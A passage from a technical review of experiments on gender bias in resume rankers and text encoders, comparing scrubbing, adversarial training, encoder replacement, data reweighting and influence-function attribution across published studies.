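On original biographies, reversal narrowed the gap for every encoder. GloVe's gap fell from 63 to 19 points, but BERT's fell only from 53 to 49. For eight of the nine encoders, scrubbing alone left a smaller gap than reversal alone.

Adding reversal to scrubbed biographies narrowed the gap for five encoders and widened it for four. It widened mostly because the ranker found more of the qualified men. With BERT, the ranker found 45 men instead of 40, and 35 women instead of 34. That ranker is more accurate for both groups but less equal between them, so whether reversal helped depends on whether an employer cares about accuracy or equality. The fairness weights again differ between the models, and with only about 50 qualified people of each gender, a few candidates can turn an improvement into a decline.

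In the 2025 experiments, Peña and colleagues used a related adversarial method on original biographies and got a stronger result. Men's share of BERT's top 500 fell from 69.4% to 54.2%, although the labels were still biased. Overall recall rose to 83.0%, compared with 78.2% for the same architecture trained on unbiased labels. It is odd that a model trained on biased scores found more of the best candidates than one trained on the correct scores. The extra training task may have helped the network learn in a way unrelated to gender, so the improvement in recall can't all be credited to removing bias.

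### Editing the biographies

Scrubbing relies on a list of gendered words written in advance. Peña and colleagues also tried to identify the words from the ranker's behaviour. They trained it on the biased scores and used integrated gradients to find the 20 words in each resume that most affected its score. They then took the 30 most frequent of these words for each combination of gender and sector, masked them along with the names, and retrained the ranker on the same biased scores.

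Men's share of the top 500 fell to 50.8% with BERT and 49.0% with RoBERTa. The masked words included "husband", which has no bearing on the job, but also words that may describe someone's work. In the education sector, "technology" and "engineering" were on the men's list, and "psychology" and "health" were on the women's. Masking these words removes professional information along with a gender cue. Losing that information hardly lowers performance on FairCVdb, where the true score depends on the sector and the merit fields but not on anything else in the biography, whereas the word "engineering" matters for a real engineering post.

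Petkova combined scrubbing with round-trip translation, which is meant to strip out features of personal style. She removed names and pronouns, replaced words like "fireman" with "firefighter", and used Google Translate to turn the biographies into French and back into English. With BERT and biased scores, women's share of the top 100 rose from 23% to 44%, and their share of the top ten from 10% to 50%.

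Petkova tested scrubbing and translation only together, so her results don't show what translation adds. In the 2026 study, BERT's top 100 included about 42 women with scrubbing alone. The two models differ in design and selection, but this figure is similar to Petkova's, which suggests that translation contributed little on this dataset.

Petkova's results also show why accuracy is a poor guide to bias. The average error against the unbiased scores barely changed, from 0.050 to 0.049, even though the gap nearly closed. Suppose the penalty is 0.10. A model that reproduces it is wrong by 0.10 for women and by nothing for men, which averages 0.05. A model that can't detect gender takes about 0.05 off everyone's score, so its average error is also about 0.05. But that equal reduction keeps candidates in the same order as the unbiased scores, so women no longer lose places.

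### Setting a gender effect in the candidate pool

FairCVdb biases the labels while keeping the merits of men and women equal. In the synthetic resumes of Iommi and colleagues, the scoring rule ignores gender but the candidates themselves differ, with an adjustable parameter linking gender to working hours. They generated the resumes with a structural causal model, a set of equations that produces each feature from the features that cause it. They based the causal links on four interviews with HR staff at three Italian companies and estimated the equations from data.

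Before any adjustment, 76% of the men and 41% of the women and non-binary candidates want full-time work, and about 87% of the jobs are full-time. The parameter shifts these preferences for one group at a time. Between its extremes, the share of women and non-binary candidates who want part-time work ranges from 2% to 99%, while the men's preferences stay the same.

Iommi and colleagues generated 300 job offers and 1,000 resumes in each of ten runs. They scored every resume with a fixed formula that rewards matching education, experience, skills and working hours. When the formula gave working hours no weight, candidates' preferences for part-time work had no effect on the ranking. When it did give them weight, fewer women and non-binary candidates reached the top as their preferences shifted towards part-time work, and the drop was steeper with a larger weight. The gap disappeared when they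 and men had the same preferences, with about 25% of each group preferring part-time work.

Even a perfect correction for label bias would not remove a gap of this kind, because the labels are not biased. Deleting names and pronouns would not remove it either, because the formula doesn't use them. To remove it, an employer would have to give working hours less weight or offer more part-time jobs.

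The generator produces only tables, and Iommi and colleagues did not train a ranker on them, so their experiment can't show how an encoder would respond to the same difference in written resumes. The dataset in *D-BIAS* combines more of the causes, with more men than women, biased outcomes and a hidden factor (scholastic aptitude) that affects the result. It also has no resume text.

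## Experiments that change the encoder and keep the training data

On FairCVdb, switching from biased to fair labels while keeping the same encoder removed almost the whole gender gap. In the reverse experiment, researchers alter or replace the encoder, fine-tune every version on the same data, and check whether the gap changes.

Changing the encoder while keeping the fine-tuning data fixed tests the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that associations from pretraining survive fine-tuning and affect the final model's behavior. If the hypothesis is right, an encoder with weaker gender associations should lead to a smaller gap. If the gap stays the same, the fine-tuning data must be enough to produce it. Even then, the original encoder's associations may also be enough to produce a gap when the fine-tuning data is balanced.

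### RoBERTa with and without its pretraining

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, ran the original test with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. They fine-tuned it on the BIOS dataset, which has over 400,000 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. The model had to identify each person's occupation from a biography without pronouns. The labels are the people's occupations, so they don't reflect recruiters' decisions.

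The gap was measured separately for each occupation. For surgeons, it is the share of female surgeons whom the model identifies as surgeons, divided by the same share for male surgeons. Male surgeons were about 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to be correctly identified.

For the encoder's own bias, they compared how probable RoBERTa finds "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse" before any fine-tuning:

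encoder bias = log(p_she / q_she) − log(p_he / q_he)

Here p is the probability for the full sentence and q is the probability with the occupation hidden. Dividing by q corrects for one pronoun being more common overall. A positive result means RoBERTa associates the occupation with women.

Steed and colleagues then changed the encoder in three ways. They replaced all its weights with random ones, which removes pretraining altogether, and averaged the results of ten trials. They added random noise to its word embeddings. And they applied SentDebias, a method that estimates the directions in which embeddings vary with gender and subtracts that component:

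new embedding = old embedding − γ × (gender component)

The standard strength is γ = 1, which removes the gender component. Steed and colleagues tried values from −50 to 50, where negative values add to the component. By the formula, γ = 50 leaves a component 49 times the original size and pointing the other way, which is an extreme edit rather than a more thorough removal.

The table shows how strongly the 28 encoder biases and the 28 occupation gaps correlated with those of unmodified RoBERTa. A correlation of 1 means the same pattern across occupations, and 0 means no relation.

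| Change to the encoder | Correlation of encoder biases | Correlation of occupation gaps after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| SentDebias, γ = 50 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Without pretraining, the encoder's original pattern of bias disappeared, but the pattern of gaps after fine-tuning hardly changed. Uniform noise left the encoder biases mostly intact but disturbed the gaps more than any other change, which is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis.

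A correlation measures whether the gaps follow the same pattern, but not whether they changed size. If removing pretraining had halved every gap on the logarithmic scale, the correlation would still be 1. However, Steed and colleagues also plotted the gaps and describe their distribution as roughly stable. The 1.3 ratio for surgeons stayed the same at every strength of SentDebias.

### What the regression found

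To compare the two possible sources, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression across the versions of the model:

log(gap ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × encoder bias + β₂ × women's share of the occupation + f + c

The terms f and c absorb constant differences between test sentences and between model versions. If bias transfer were the main cause, β₁ should be positive and larger than β₂. Across the pretrained versions, β₁ was −0.018 and β₂ was 0.633.

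When women's share of an occupation is ten percentage points higher, the ratio of the women's identification rate to the men's is about 6.5% higher. For example, if the model identifies 60% of the women and 80% of the men in one occupation, the ratio is 0.75, and the expected ratio in an occupation with ten points more women is 0.80. By comparison, lowering the encoder bias by 0.3, as SentDebias did for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio.

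In unmodified RoBERTa, encoder bias and the occupation gaps correlated at 0.43. But once the regression included women's share, the coefficient on encoder bias changed from 0.043 to −0.068, and the explained variation rose from 3% to 50%.

The standard errors reported for these estimates are probably too small. They are calculated as if the main regression's 6,020 observations were independent, but those observations come from the same 28 occupations, tested repeatedly with different sentences and versions of the model.

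### Why rebalancing did so little

If women's share of an occupation explains the gaps, equalising it should reduce them. Steed and colleagues deleted biographies of the more common gender in each occupation until men and women were equal in number, then fine-tuned pretrained RoBERTa again. The new gaps correlated with the original ones at 0.94.

In balanced data, a cue that a person is a woman no longer makes any occupation more or less likely, so a model that learned only from the gender counts would stop using it. The remaining gaps need another explanation. Female surgeons' biographies may describe their work in words that are more common in other occupations, and deleting some of the men's biographies doesn't change those words. RoBERTa may also contribute its own association between surgeons and men. Balanced sampling had just as little effect when Kumar and colleagues tried it on job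 advertisements.

Resampling therefore may not fix the gap, even if the data statistically explains it. The regression predicts which occupations have large gaps, but women's share may be a proxy for differences in wording that the researchers didn't measure.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of the experiment with BERT. They also found that altering the encoder or resampling the biographies changed the gaps little. Changing the wording worked better. They searched the biographies' vocabulary for words whose BERT embeddings were close to those of "he" and "she", checked the results by hand, and deleted the top 75 from all the biographies. The gap then shrank in every occupation with pretrained BERT and was almost zero without pretraining.

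This paper's abstract contradicts its body on the effect of small changes to the data. According to the abstract, "even slight changes to co-occurrence rates" have a significant effect on a pretrained model. In the body, resampling has no visible effect on pretrained BERT, and the conclusions include a warning that pretrained models may resist such simple changes. The experiments support the body. Deleting 75 gendered words from every biography is a substantial edit, and the paper shows its effect only in charts, with no number for the size of the reduction.

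### The same stereotypes in both sets of text

Women's share of an occupation in the fine-tuning data tends to match their share in the pretraining text. If few surgeons in the biographies are women, the web pages RoBERTa learned from probably mention few female surgeons too. A regression can't reliably separate the effects of the two sources when they share a pattern, and it tends to attribute the effect to whichever variable measures the pattern more accurately. Women's share is an exact count, while the pronoun test infers encoder bias from a handful of sentences.

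Results from the randomly initialised model address much of this objection. The model was never trained on the pretraining text, so its gaps can only come from the biographies. Their pattern matches the pretrained model's at 0.93, so the biographies are enough to produce the pattern.

To test whether pretraining would also be enough to produce a gap, researchers need to fine-tune models with and without pretraining on data that would not itself cause one. For occupations, Steed and colleagues report results on balanced data only for the pretrained model.

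Steed and colleagues ran something close to the full comparison on another task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Classifiers for this task often flag harmless comments that contain a term for a group, such as "gay". Steed and colleagues removed all comments containing such terms from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model's biases still followed the original pattern, with a correlation of 0.93. Without pretraining, the correlation fell to 0.09. The pretrained model's bias against the terms must therefore have come largely from pretraining. This is the clearest bias transfer in the study, and it appeared only when the terms were absent from the fine-tuning data.

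Random initialisation also removes everything the encoder had learned besides gender bias, and accuracy on the biographies fell from 86.3% to 80.4%. A model that extracts less information from descriptions of work may rely more on gendered wording, which could offset some of the benefit of removing RoBERTa's gender associations.

All these models are classifiers, and an encoder effect that is negligible in a classifier may be larger in a ranker. A classifier learns its scoring rule from scratch, as the FairCVdb networks do, while a cosine-similarity ranker starts with the weight the encoder gives to gender. A ranker also has to order applicants for the same job, while these classifiers only separate occupations such as surgeon, nurse and teacher.

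### Debiasing an encoder before fine-tuning

Some developers would like to correct an encoder once and reuse it for many tasks. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) tested whether such a correction persists after further fine-tuning in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. For the occupation task, they split the biographies into halves A and B. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on half A with adversarial training, a method similar to the gradient reversal described earlier. They then replaced the output layer with a new one and fine-tuned on half B without adversarial training.

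| Training | Average gap between men's and women's true-positive rates (points) |
|---|---|
| Half B only | 13.8 |
| Half A, then half B | 12.6 |
| Half A with debiasing, then half B | 12.0 |
| Half B only, with debiasing | 9.6 |

Debiasing in the first round of training lowered the gap by 1.8 points compared with training on half B alone. A first round without debiasing lowered it by 1.2 points, so that much of the drop came from the extra training. The remaining 0.6 points is about as large as the variation between training runs. Debiasing during the final fine-tuning lowered the gap by 4.2 points.

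Each half has about 128,000 training biographies, which seems to be enough to undo most of the correction. This fits the results of Steed and colleagues, although Jin and colleagues emphasise that any of the benefit transfers. Their evidence for transfer is stronger in hate speech detection, where debiasing on one dataset often reduced bias after fine-tuning on another.

They also found that an earlier round of training can increase bias. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify which person a pronoun refers to, then tested it on sentences that either fit or contradict stereotypes about occupations. F1, an accuracy score out of 100, differed by 8.0 points between the two kinds of sentence. The difference rose to 10.5 points if the model had first trained on the biographies, with the same final training data. With debiasing during that first round, it was 9.3 points, but the runs varied too much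 to be sure that debiasing helped. In this case, bias from earlier training did survive, but it came from an intermediate dataset rather than pretraining. Training on general retrieval data could affect a search encoder in the same way.

### Prompted models and image models

A developer can also adapt a language model with a prompt, without changing its weights. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* (2024) compared the gender biases of pretrained and prompted Mistral, Falcon and Llama models on a pronoun task. The biases correlated at 0.94 or more, and still at 0.92 or more when the prompt included an instruction to be fair or to be biased.

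These high correlations are expected because nothing inside the model has changed. But they suggest that telling a chat model to treat men and women equally when it reranks a shortlist may leave most of the original pattern in place.

Image models gave a different result. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) chose ten models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias from the CLIP family, which embeds images and text in the same space. They connected each one to the same language model to answer questions about images and write captions. They then compared each CLIP model's bias with that of the combined system, on several measures of gender, skin tone and ethnicity bias. The strongest of the 28 correlations was 0.61, and none was statistically significant.

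With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so this study could easily have missed moderate transfer. But Ramos and colleagues also found a reason to expect little transfer. They froze both CLIP and the language model, and trained only a small network that converts CLIP's embeddings into a form the language model can use. Because all ten embedding spaces had to fit the same language model, the conversion removed most of the differences between them, raising their average similarity from 0.940 to 0.994.

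### Crossing encoders with datasets

Replacing one encoder shows whether the gender gap changes, but not whether it would change with other training data. In a crossed design, researchers fine-tune every encoder on every dataset and check whether the gaps are similar among models that share an encoder or among models that share a dataset.

Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, paired each of two encoders with each of 19 Bengali datasets for sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. The encoder mBERT covers 104 languages, while BanglaBERT is specific to Bengali. The researchers gave the resulting 38 models pairs of sentences that differed in whether they mentioned a man or a woman. Twenty-three models scored the male versions higher, nine scored the female versions higher, and six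 showed no consistent preference.

Their results can be sorted by dataset:

| Result when the encoder changes | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Same gender favoured with both encoders | 9 |
| Opposite genders favoured | 4 |
| A clear preference with only one encoder | 6 |

Among the 13 datasets that gave a clear preference with both encoders, nine favoured the same gender with both. Because most models favoured men whatever their training data, we would expect about eight matches even if a dataset's results with the two encoders were unrelated. The nine matches are therefore little evidence that the dataset usually decides the direction of bias. The direction depended on the combination of dataset and encoder. Das and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the reversals may come from chance in training.

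Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions and answers. They called this cross-tuning and repeated each combination of model and collection with three random seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it.

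The finished models grouped more by pretrained model than by instruction data. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well separated the groups are, was 0.104 for pretrained model and 0.028 for instruction data. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped substantially in both cases. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

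This is the opposite of what Steed and colleagues found, but the experiment differs in ways that favour a pretraining explanation. Itzhak and colleagues trained their main models with LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so a difference between them needn't come from the pretraining text. The instruction data had little to do with most of the biases tested, whereas the biographies in Steed and colleagues' experiment contained direct evidence about gender and occupation.

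### Following one model through its training

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared four stages of the same model, Olmo 3, using 4,442 prompts that asked for random choices, such as naming a popular butterfly. They asked each question 30 times in the same words, then put it into 30 everyday situations. They called a bias deep if the model kept giving the same answer in both cases, and shallow if the preference depended on the original wording.

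| Training stage | Deep bias (share of prompts) | Shallow bias (share of prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| Final stage (reinforcement learning) | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most of the deep bias was already present after pretraining, and later training added mainly shallow bias. After supervised fine-tuning, the most persistent preferences matched the pretrained model's top answer 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the least persistent.

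Vo and colleagues conclude that deep biases are also harder to remove. Their improved system prompt supports this better than their LoRA training does. The prompt removed about 15% of the deep bias and 23% of the shallow bias. Training the model with LoRA to vary its answers reduced deep bias by 4.5 percentage points and shallow bias by 10.3, but deep bias started lower, so each fell by about 40% of its starting level.

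The study concerns a preference for monarch butterflies, which is very different from a gender gap in a ranking, but it gives a reason to test a ranker with several wordings of the same job post. A preference for men that appears with only one wording is less likely to be a stable association from pretraining.

### Does the amount of adaptation explain the disagreement?

In the illustrative model of fine-tuning, an encoder's initial bias fades as training examples accumulate. If this fading explains the disagreement, bias should transfer strongly with little adaptation and weakly with a lot.

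| Study | Adaptation | Did the original bias carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* | Prompt only | Almost entirely |
| Das and colleagues | Fine-tuning, about 16,000 examples per dataset on average | Depended on the dataset |
| Jin and colleagues (occupations) | Fine-tuning, about 128,000 examples | Debiasing mostly faded |
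| Steed and colleagues (occupations) | Fine-tuning, roughly 300,000 examples | Hardly any effect |
| Itzhak and colleagues | Mostly LoRA, about 350,000 examples | More than the effect of the new data |
| Ramos and colleagues | Frozen encoder, new connecting network, over 558,000 examples | None detected |

The first four rows fit the prediction, but the last two don't. Itzhak and colleagues used slightly more examples than Steed and colleagues, and the pretrained model still mattered more than the new data. In the CLIP study, the encoder's weights never changed, yet there was no detectable transfer.

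A further test by Jin and colleagues also counts against a simple version of the idea that fine-tuning erases a correction. If it does, limiting the changes to a debiased encoder should preserve the correction. They froze the encoder in some runs and penalised its weights for moving away from their starting values in others. That penalty has the same form as the pull in the illustrative model. For hate speech and toxicity, neither method reliably kept bias lower than ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing reduced bias in one of three pairs of datasets and increased it in the other two. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder is less able to represent the new task, so the classifier relies on simple but misleading cues.

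The evidence fits better if the influence of pretraining depends on how much information the new data contains about the particular bias. The biographies contain hundreds of thousands of examples that connect gendered wording with occupations, and fine-tuning on them overwrote RoBERTa's associations. General instructions contain little about anchoring, so fine-tuning on even 350,000 of them left much of the original pattern in place. In the toxicity experiment, Steed and colleagues removed only the comments that mentioned the groups, and pretraining then determined the result. According to Ramos and colleagues, Wang and Russakovsky similarly found that pretraining bias affected finished vision models only if the fine-tuning data was scarce or biased.

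This explanation is an interpretation of studies that measured different biases on different scales, so it needs a direct test. Researchers could fine-tune two encoders on increasingly large samples of the same hiring records and see when the gender gaps converge. None of the experiments above did this, and none used a resume ranker.

The total number of hiring decisions used to train a ranker may be a poor guide to how much encoder bias remains. The records used in *ConFit v2* contain only about five decisions per job post. If most of those decisions concern software engineers, fine-tuning could overwrite the encoder's gender associations for software engineering posts but leave them almost unchanged for an occupation with a few dozen decisions. Swapping the encoder might then barely change the average gender gap but still change which candidates reach the top ten for the rarer jobs.

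## Experiments that change the training data or the training method

Hiring records are easier to change than an encoder. A developer can drop records, weight them, correct their labels or edit the resumes, then fine-tune the same encoder again and see whether the gender gap changes. The developer can also run this kind of test by changing the training method while keeping the encoder and the records fixed.

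### What each change to the records removes

Suppose a firm has records of its decisions on 700 men and 300 women who were equally qualified. Its recruiters accepted 140 of the men (20%) and 42 of the women (14%), so the records contain both sample imbalance and label bias.

| Change to the records | Acceptance rate, men | Acceptance rate, women | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 14% | Nothing |
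| Delete 400 men at random | 20% | 14% | Sample imbalance |
| Weight records by gender | 20% | 14% | Sample imbalance |
| Weight records by gender and label | 50% | 50% | Sample and label imbalance |
| Relabel 18 rejected women as accepted | 20% | 20% | Label imbalance |
| Add a twin of every resume, with the same label | 18.2% | 18.2% | Both, for the swapped cues only |

Balancing the number of men and women, either by deleting men's records or by giving women's records more weight, leaves the recruiters' penalty in place. Weighting by gender and label makes each of the four groups (accepted men, rejected men, accepted women, rejected women) count equally. Each accepted woman's record then has a weight of 5.95, compared with 1.79 for each accepted man's. Because only 42 accepted women's resumes make up a quarter of the total weight, the scores for women become noisier.

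Equal acceptance rates are the right target here only because the candidates are equally qualified. If they weren't, equalising the rates would introduce a new error. Relabelling has a similar problem, since it requires knowing which 18 women the recruiters should have accepted.

Adding counterfactual twins requires no such judgement. Each resume appears once with masculine cues and once with feminine cues, with the same label both times, so the swapped cues can't help predict the label. In the illustrative model of fine-tuning, a biased encoder trained on 1,000 biased decisions ended with a gender weight of −0.20. Adding twins doubles the examples, reduces the label penalty on the swapped cues to zero and raises the variance to 0.25, which leaves a weight of about −0.03. But wording, hobbies and career gaps keep their old relation to the labels, so the model can still learn the penalty from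 them.

In *IFFair*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several corrections on tabular data. The figures below come from a small neural network that uses census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The error-rate gap combines the differences between men and women in false-positive and true-positive rates.

| Training data | Men minus women, predicted high earners (points) | Error-rate gap | Accuracy |
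|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19.3 | 0.202 | 84.2% |
| Gender column removed | 19.0 | 0.180 | 84.3% |
| Weighted by gender | 18.5 | 0.194 | 84.4% |
| Weighted by gender and label | 20.2 | 0.109 | 80.3% |

Removing the gender column or balancing the genders had very little effect. Weighting by gender and label nearly halved the error-rate gap but slightly widened the gap in predictions, probably because the weights also made the model predict high incomes more often. A ranker with a fixed top ten would not have that side effect. On records of law students, however, removing the gender column raised the error-rate gap from 0.160 to 0.247, and weighting by gender raised it to 0.263.

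In *Enhancing gender equity in resume job matching via debiasing-assisted deep generative model*, Tyagi and colleagues (2024) combined gender-weighted sampling with debiased word embeddings in a classifier that assigns resumes to job categories. They found that the gap between men's and women's true-positive rates correlated with the gender imbalance of each profession. This correlation may not mean that resampling would shrink the gaps, because Steed and colleagues found a similar relation in biographies, where balancing the counts hardly changed them. Separating the effects of the sampling and the embeddings also requires a run with each change alone.

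### Data that offsets the encoder's bias

Fine-tuning data can also compensate for a bias that came from pretraining, as Wang and Russakovsky (2023) showed with image models in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They trained one model to recognise gender in photographs of faces and three control models to recognise hats, fringes and chubbiness. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 photographs to detect each of 11 other attributes, such as earrings. The gender-trained model ended up no more biased than the most biased control for seven attributes, but more biased for the other four.

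The pretrained bias mattered more when the attribute was strongly tied to gender in the fine-tuning data and when gender was easier to see than the attribute. It had less effect with more data, and the gender-trained and control models converged at about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. A resume ranker may be closer to the bags-under-the-eyes case, because a first name is easier to learn from than years of relevant experience.

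Next, they fine-tuned models that other developers had pretrained, and varied the make-up of the fine-tuning data. Men and women were always equal in number, but at the start only 20% of the photographs labelled with eye bags showed women. That share stayed at 20% in the test data. The table gives the results for one model, MoCo. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random photograph with eye bags above a random one without them, and the gap is how much more often it wrongly detected eye bags on men than on women.

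| Women among photographs with eye bags | AUC, new photographs | Gap, new photographs (points) | AUC, reweighting | Gap, reweighting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 | 0.89 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 | 0.89 | 34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 | 0.86 | 17 |

A large gap arose with equal numbers of men and women, and a modest shift in the labels removed most of it. Adding new photographs worked better than giving more weight to the old ones, which is consistent with new information usually helping more than repeated information.

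Another of their tests compares changing the encoder with changing the data. A model pretrained on ImageNet, whose images come mostly from richer countries, was fine-tuned on 128 images, a tenth of them from the diverse collection used for testing. It then recognised household objects from around the world 8.4% of the time. A model pretrained on more diverse images reached 13.1% with the same fine-tuning. Increasing the share of fine-tuning images from the diverse collection to 20%, about 13 more images, raised the ImageNet model's accuracy to 21.7%. Fine-tuning retrained every layer of these models, so the result is weaker evidence about a ranker with a frozen encoder.

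This creates a difficulty for anyone looking for the cause of a gap. If biased data can produce a gap and shifted data can cancel one that the encoder produced, then a successful rebalancing doesn't show that the old data was at fault. In the illustrative model, the gender weight is zero when

d = −L·w₀ / (n·v)

With the earlier values (w₀ = −0.10, L = 200 and v = 0.20), 1,000 labels that favour women by 0.10 would exactly cancel the encoder's penalty, as would 10,000 labels that favour them by 0.01. In both cases the gap would disappear, even though the encoder had caused all of it.

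### Tracing a gap to individual records

Data attribution estimates how much each training record contributes to a result. The direct way is to remove one record, retrain, and measure the change. For the 48,096 decisions in *ConFit v2*, that would take 48,096 training runs. Influence functions, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes as a practical substitute, estimate the change without retraining. Let G be the gender gap, θ the trained weights, ℓ(z, θ) the loss on record z, and n the number of records. Removing z changes the gap by about

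ΔG ≈ (1/n) · ∇G(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The last term is the direction in which the record's loss changes fastest with the weights. H is the Hessian, the curvature of the average loss. Multiplying by its inverse converts that direction into the shift in the weights that removing the record would cause. The first gradient converts that shift into a change in the gap.

In a small example, five of ten men and one of five women are accepted. A least-squares model with one score for men and one for women gives men 0.5 and women 0.2, a gap of 0.3.

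| Record removed | Estimated change in the gap | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted man | −0.050 | −0.056 |
| One rejected man | +0.050 | +0.056 |
| One rejected woman | −0.040 | −0.050 |
| The accepted woman | +0.160 | +0.200 |

For the accepted man, the gradient of the loss is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the inverse curvature is 15/10, so the estimate is (1/15) × 1 × 1.5 × (−0.5) = −0.05. The estimates have the right signs and order, but each is somewhat too small. The error grows for groups of records. The estimates for all four rejected women add up to a change of −0.16, while retraining without them changes the gap by −0.80. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) cites earlier findings that summed individual scores mismeasure group effects. This is a problem for studying bias, which usually comes from many records at once.

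Relabelling is easier to calculate in a linear model, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

In the example, each woman's label has weight 1/5 in the women's score, so relabelling one rejected woman as accepted raises that score by 0.2 and cuts the gap from 0.30 to 0.10.

Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, use these weights as a guide for neural networks. They rank the training examples by the size of their weight and by how closely each example activates the same neurons as the person in question. They then flip labels cumulatively in that order, retraining after each flip, until the prediction for that person changes or they reach a set limit. Trying every combination is infeasible, since 10,000 records allow about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to flip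 ten labels. Across more than 1,100 test cases from seven datasets, the method needed to change only a small share of the labels, and it was faster and more effective than the influence functions they compared it with.

A changed prediction shows that the outcome depended on those labels, but the labels may still be correct. Even in fair data, the prediction for a candidate close to the cut-off will depend on a few labels. Influence scores have the same limit, since the accepted man in the example widens the gap whether or not he deserved the job.

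### From documents to group disparities

In an early success for this method, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, traced gender bias in GloVe word vectors to individual articles in the training data, which was 20 years of the New York Times. They measured how much closer male words were to science words than to arts words and estimated how much each article contributed to that difference. They then checked the estimates by removing sets of articles and retraining. The estimates explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the actual changes.

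Removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the association. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe, less than 1% of the total, also cut the effect size in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11. Many of the articles that strengthened the bias were about male scientists and engineers, including obituaries. One that weakened it was about the glass ceiling for women in astronomy. Some influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, so a keyword search would have missed them.

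Part of this success comes from a weakness in the measure. Rare words such as "hers" and "astronomy" had unstable vectors, which a handful of articles could change greatly. An article can therefore strongly affect the score without much affecting how the vectors represent women in general. These vectors are also far simpler than current encoders.

Yang and colleagues apply the idea to group disparities in a classifier. They estimate each training record's effect on the total loss for each of two groups and take the difference. They then give less weight to records whose removal would help the disadvantaged group more than the other, while limiting the drop in accuracy. With logistic regression, this cut four measures of disparity by 54% to 82% on average across seven datasets. With the neural network on census records, the gap between the groups' shares of predicted high earners fell only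 from 19.3 to 17.3 percentage points. For that network, they calculated influence for the last layer alone, because the formula needs a simpler loss surface than a full network has.

### Why attribution is weaker for large models

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop before that, so the starting weights still affect the result. A calculation over the hiring records leaves those weights out, and can therefore attribute an encoder's bias to records that push the model toward the same bias.

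The formula also treats each record's loss as independent of the other records, but with in-batch negatives, removing one accepted resume changes the losses for the other posts in its batch.

The Hessian of a large model is also too big to invert, so researchers approximate it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three approximations on GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical pattern. If only the model trained with those sentences learned the pattern, it must have learned it from them, and a good attribution method should identify them.

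One of the patterns involves gender, as in "the boy hurt himself" rather than "herself". For the largest model, at most 30% of the ten sentences ranked highest by influence functions contained this pattern. Most of the rest were still related to it, such as "the boy hurt his knee", so they may well have helped to teach it. A plain keyword method found sentences with the pattern every time. For another pattern, seen in sentences such as "there are few cars", influence functions reached 86%.

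For gender agreement, the influence scores worked only when the researchers compared each training sentence's influence on the correct and the incorrect version. A resume ranker could use the same contrast with counterfactual twins, by attributing the difference between the twins' ranking scores instead of one candidate's score. But Sindlinger and colleagues used small models and one training run per setting, and influence estimates can change from run to run. For a ranker, retraining without whole blocks of records, such as one recruiter's decisions, is safer than relying on a list of single records.

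### Distillation and binary fine-tuning

The training method can also change how an encoder treats gender. In the October 2026 audit of six embedding models, Yadav compared two ways of fine-tuning the multilingual encoder E5-Base. Binary fine-tuning trains the model to separate relevant from irrelevant pairs of texts. Knowledge distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, here the original E5-Base.

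Yadav measured the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies within each of 28 occupations, and interpreted lower similarity as greater gender bias.

| Model | Average similarity | Change from the base model (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Base | 0.776 | | |
| Binary fine-tuning | 0.764 | −0.012 (−0.028 to 0.002) | 0.218 |
| Distillation | 0.599 | −0.177 (−0.187 to −0.167) | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |

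The drop after distillation is large, but Yadav cautions against treating it alone as evidence of more bias. Subtracting the average embedding first, or removing the directions in which the embeddings varied most, made the difference unstable and sometimes reversed its sign.

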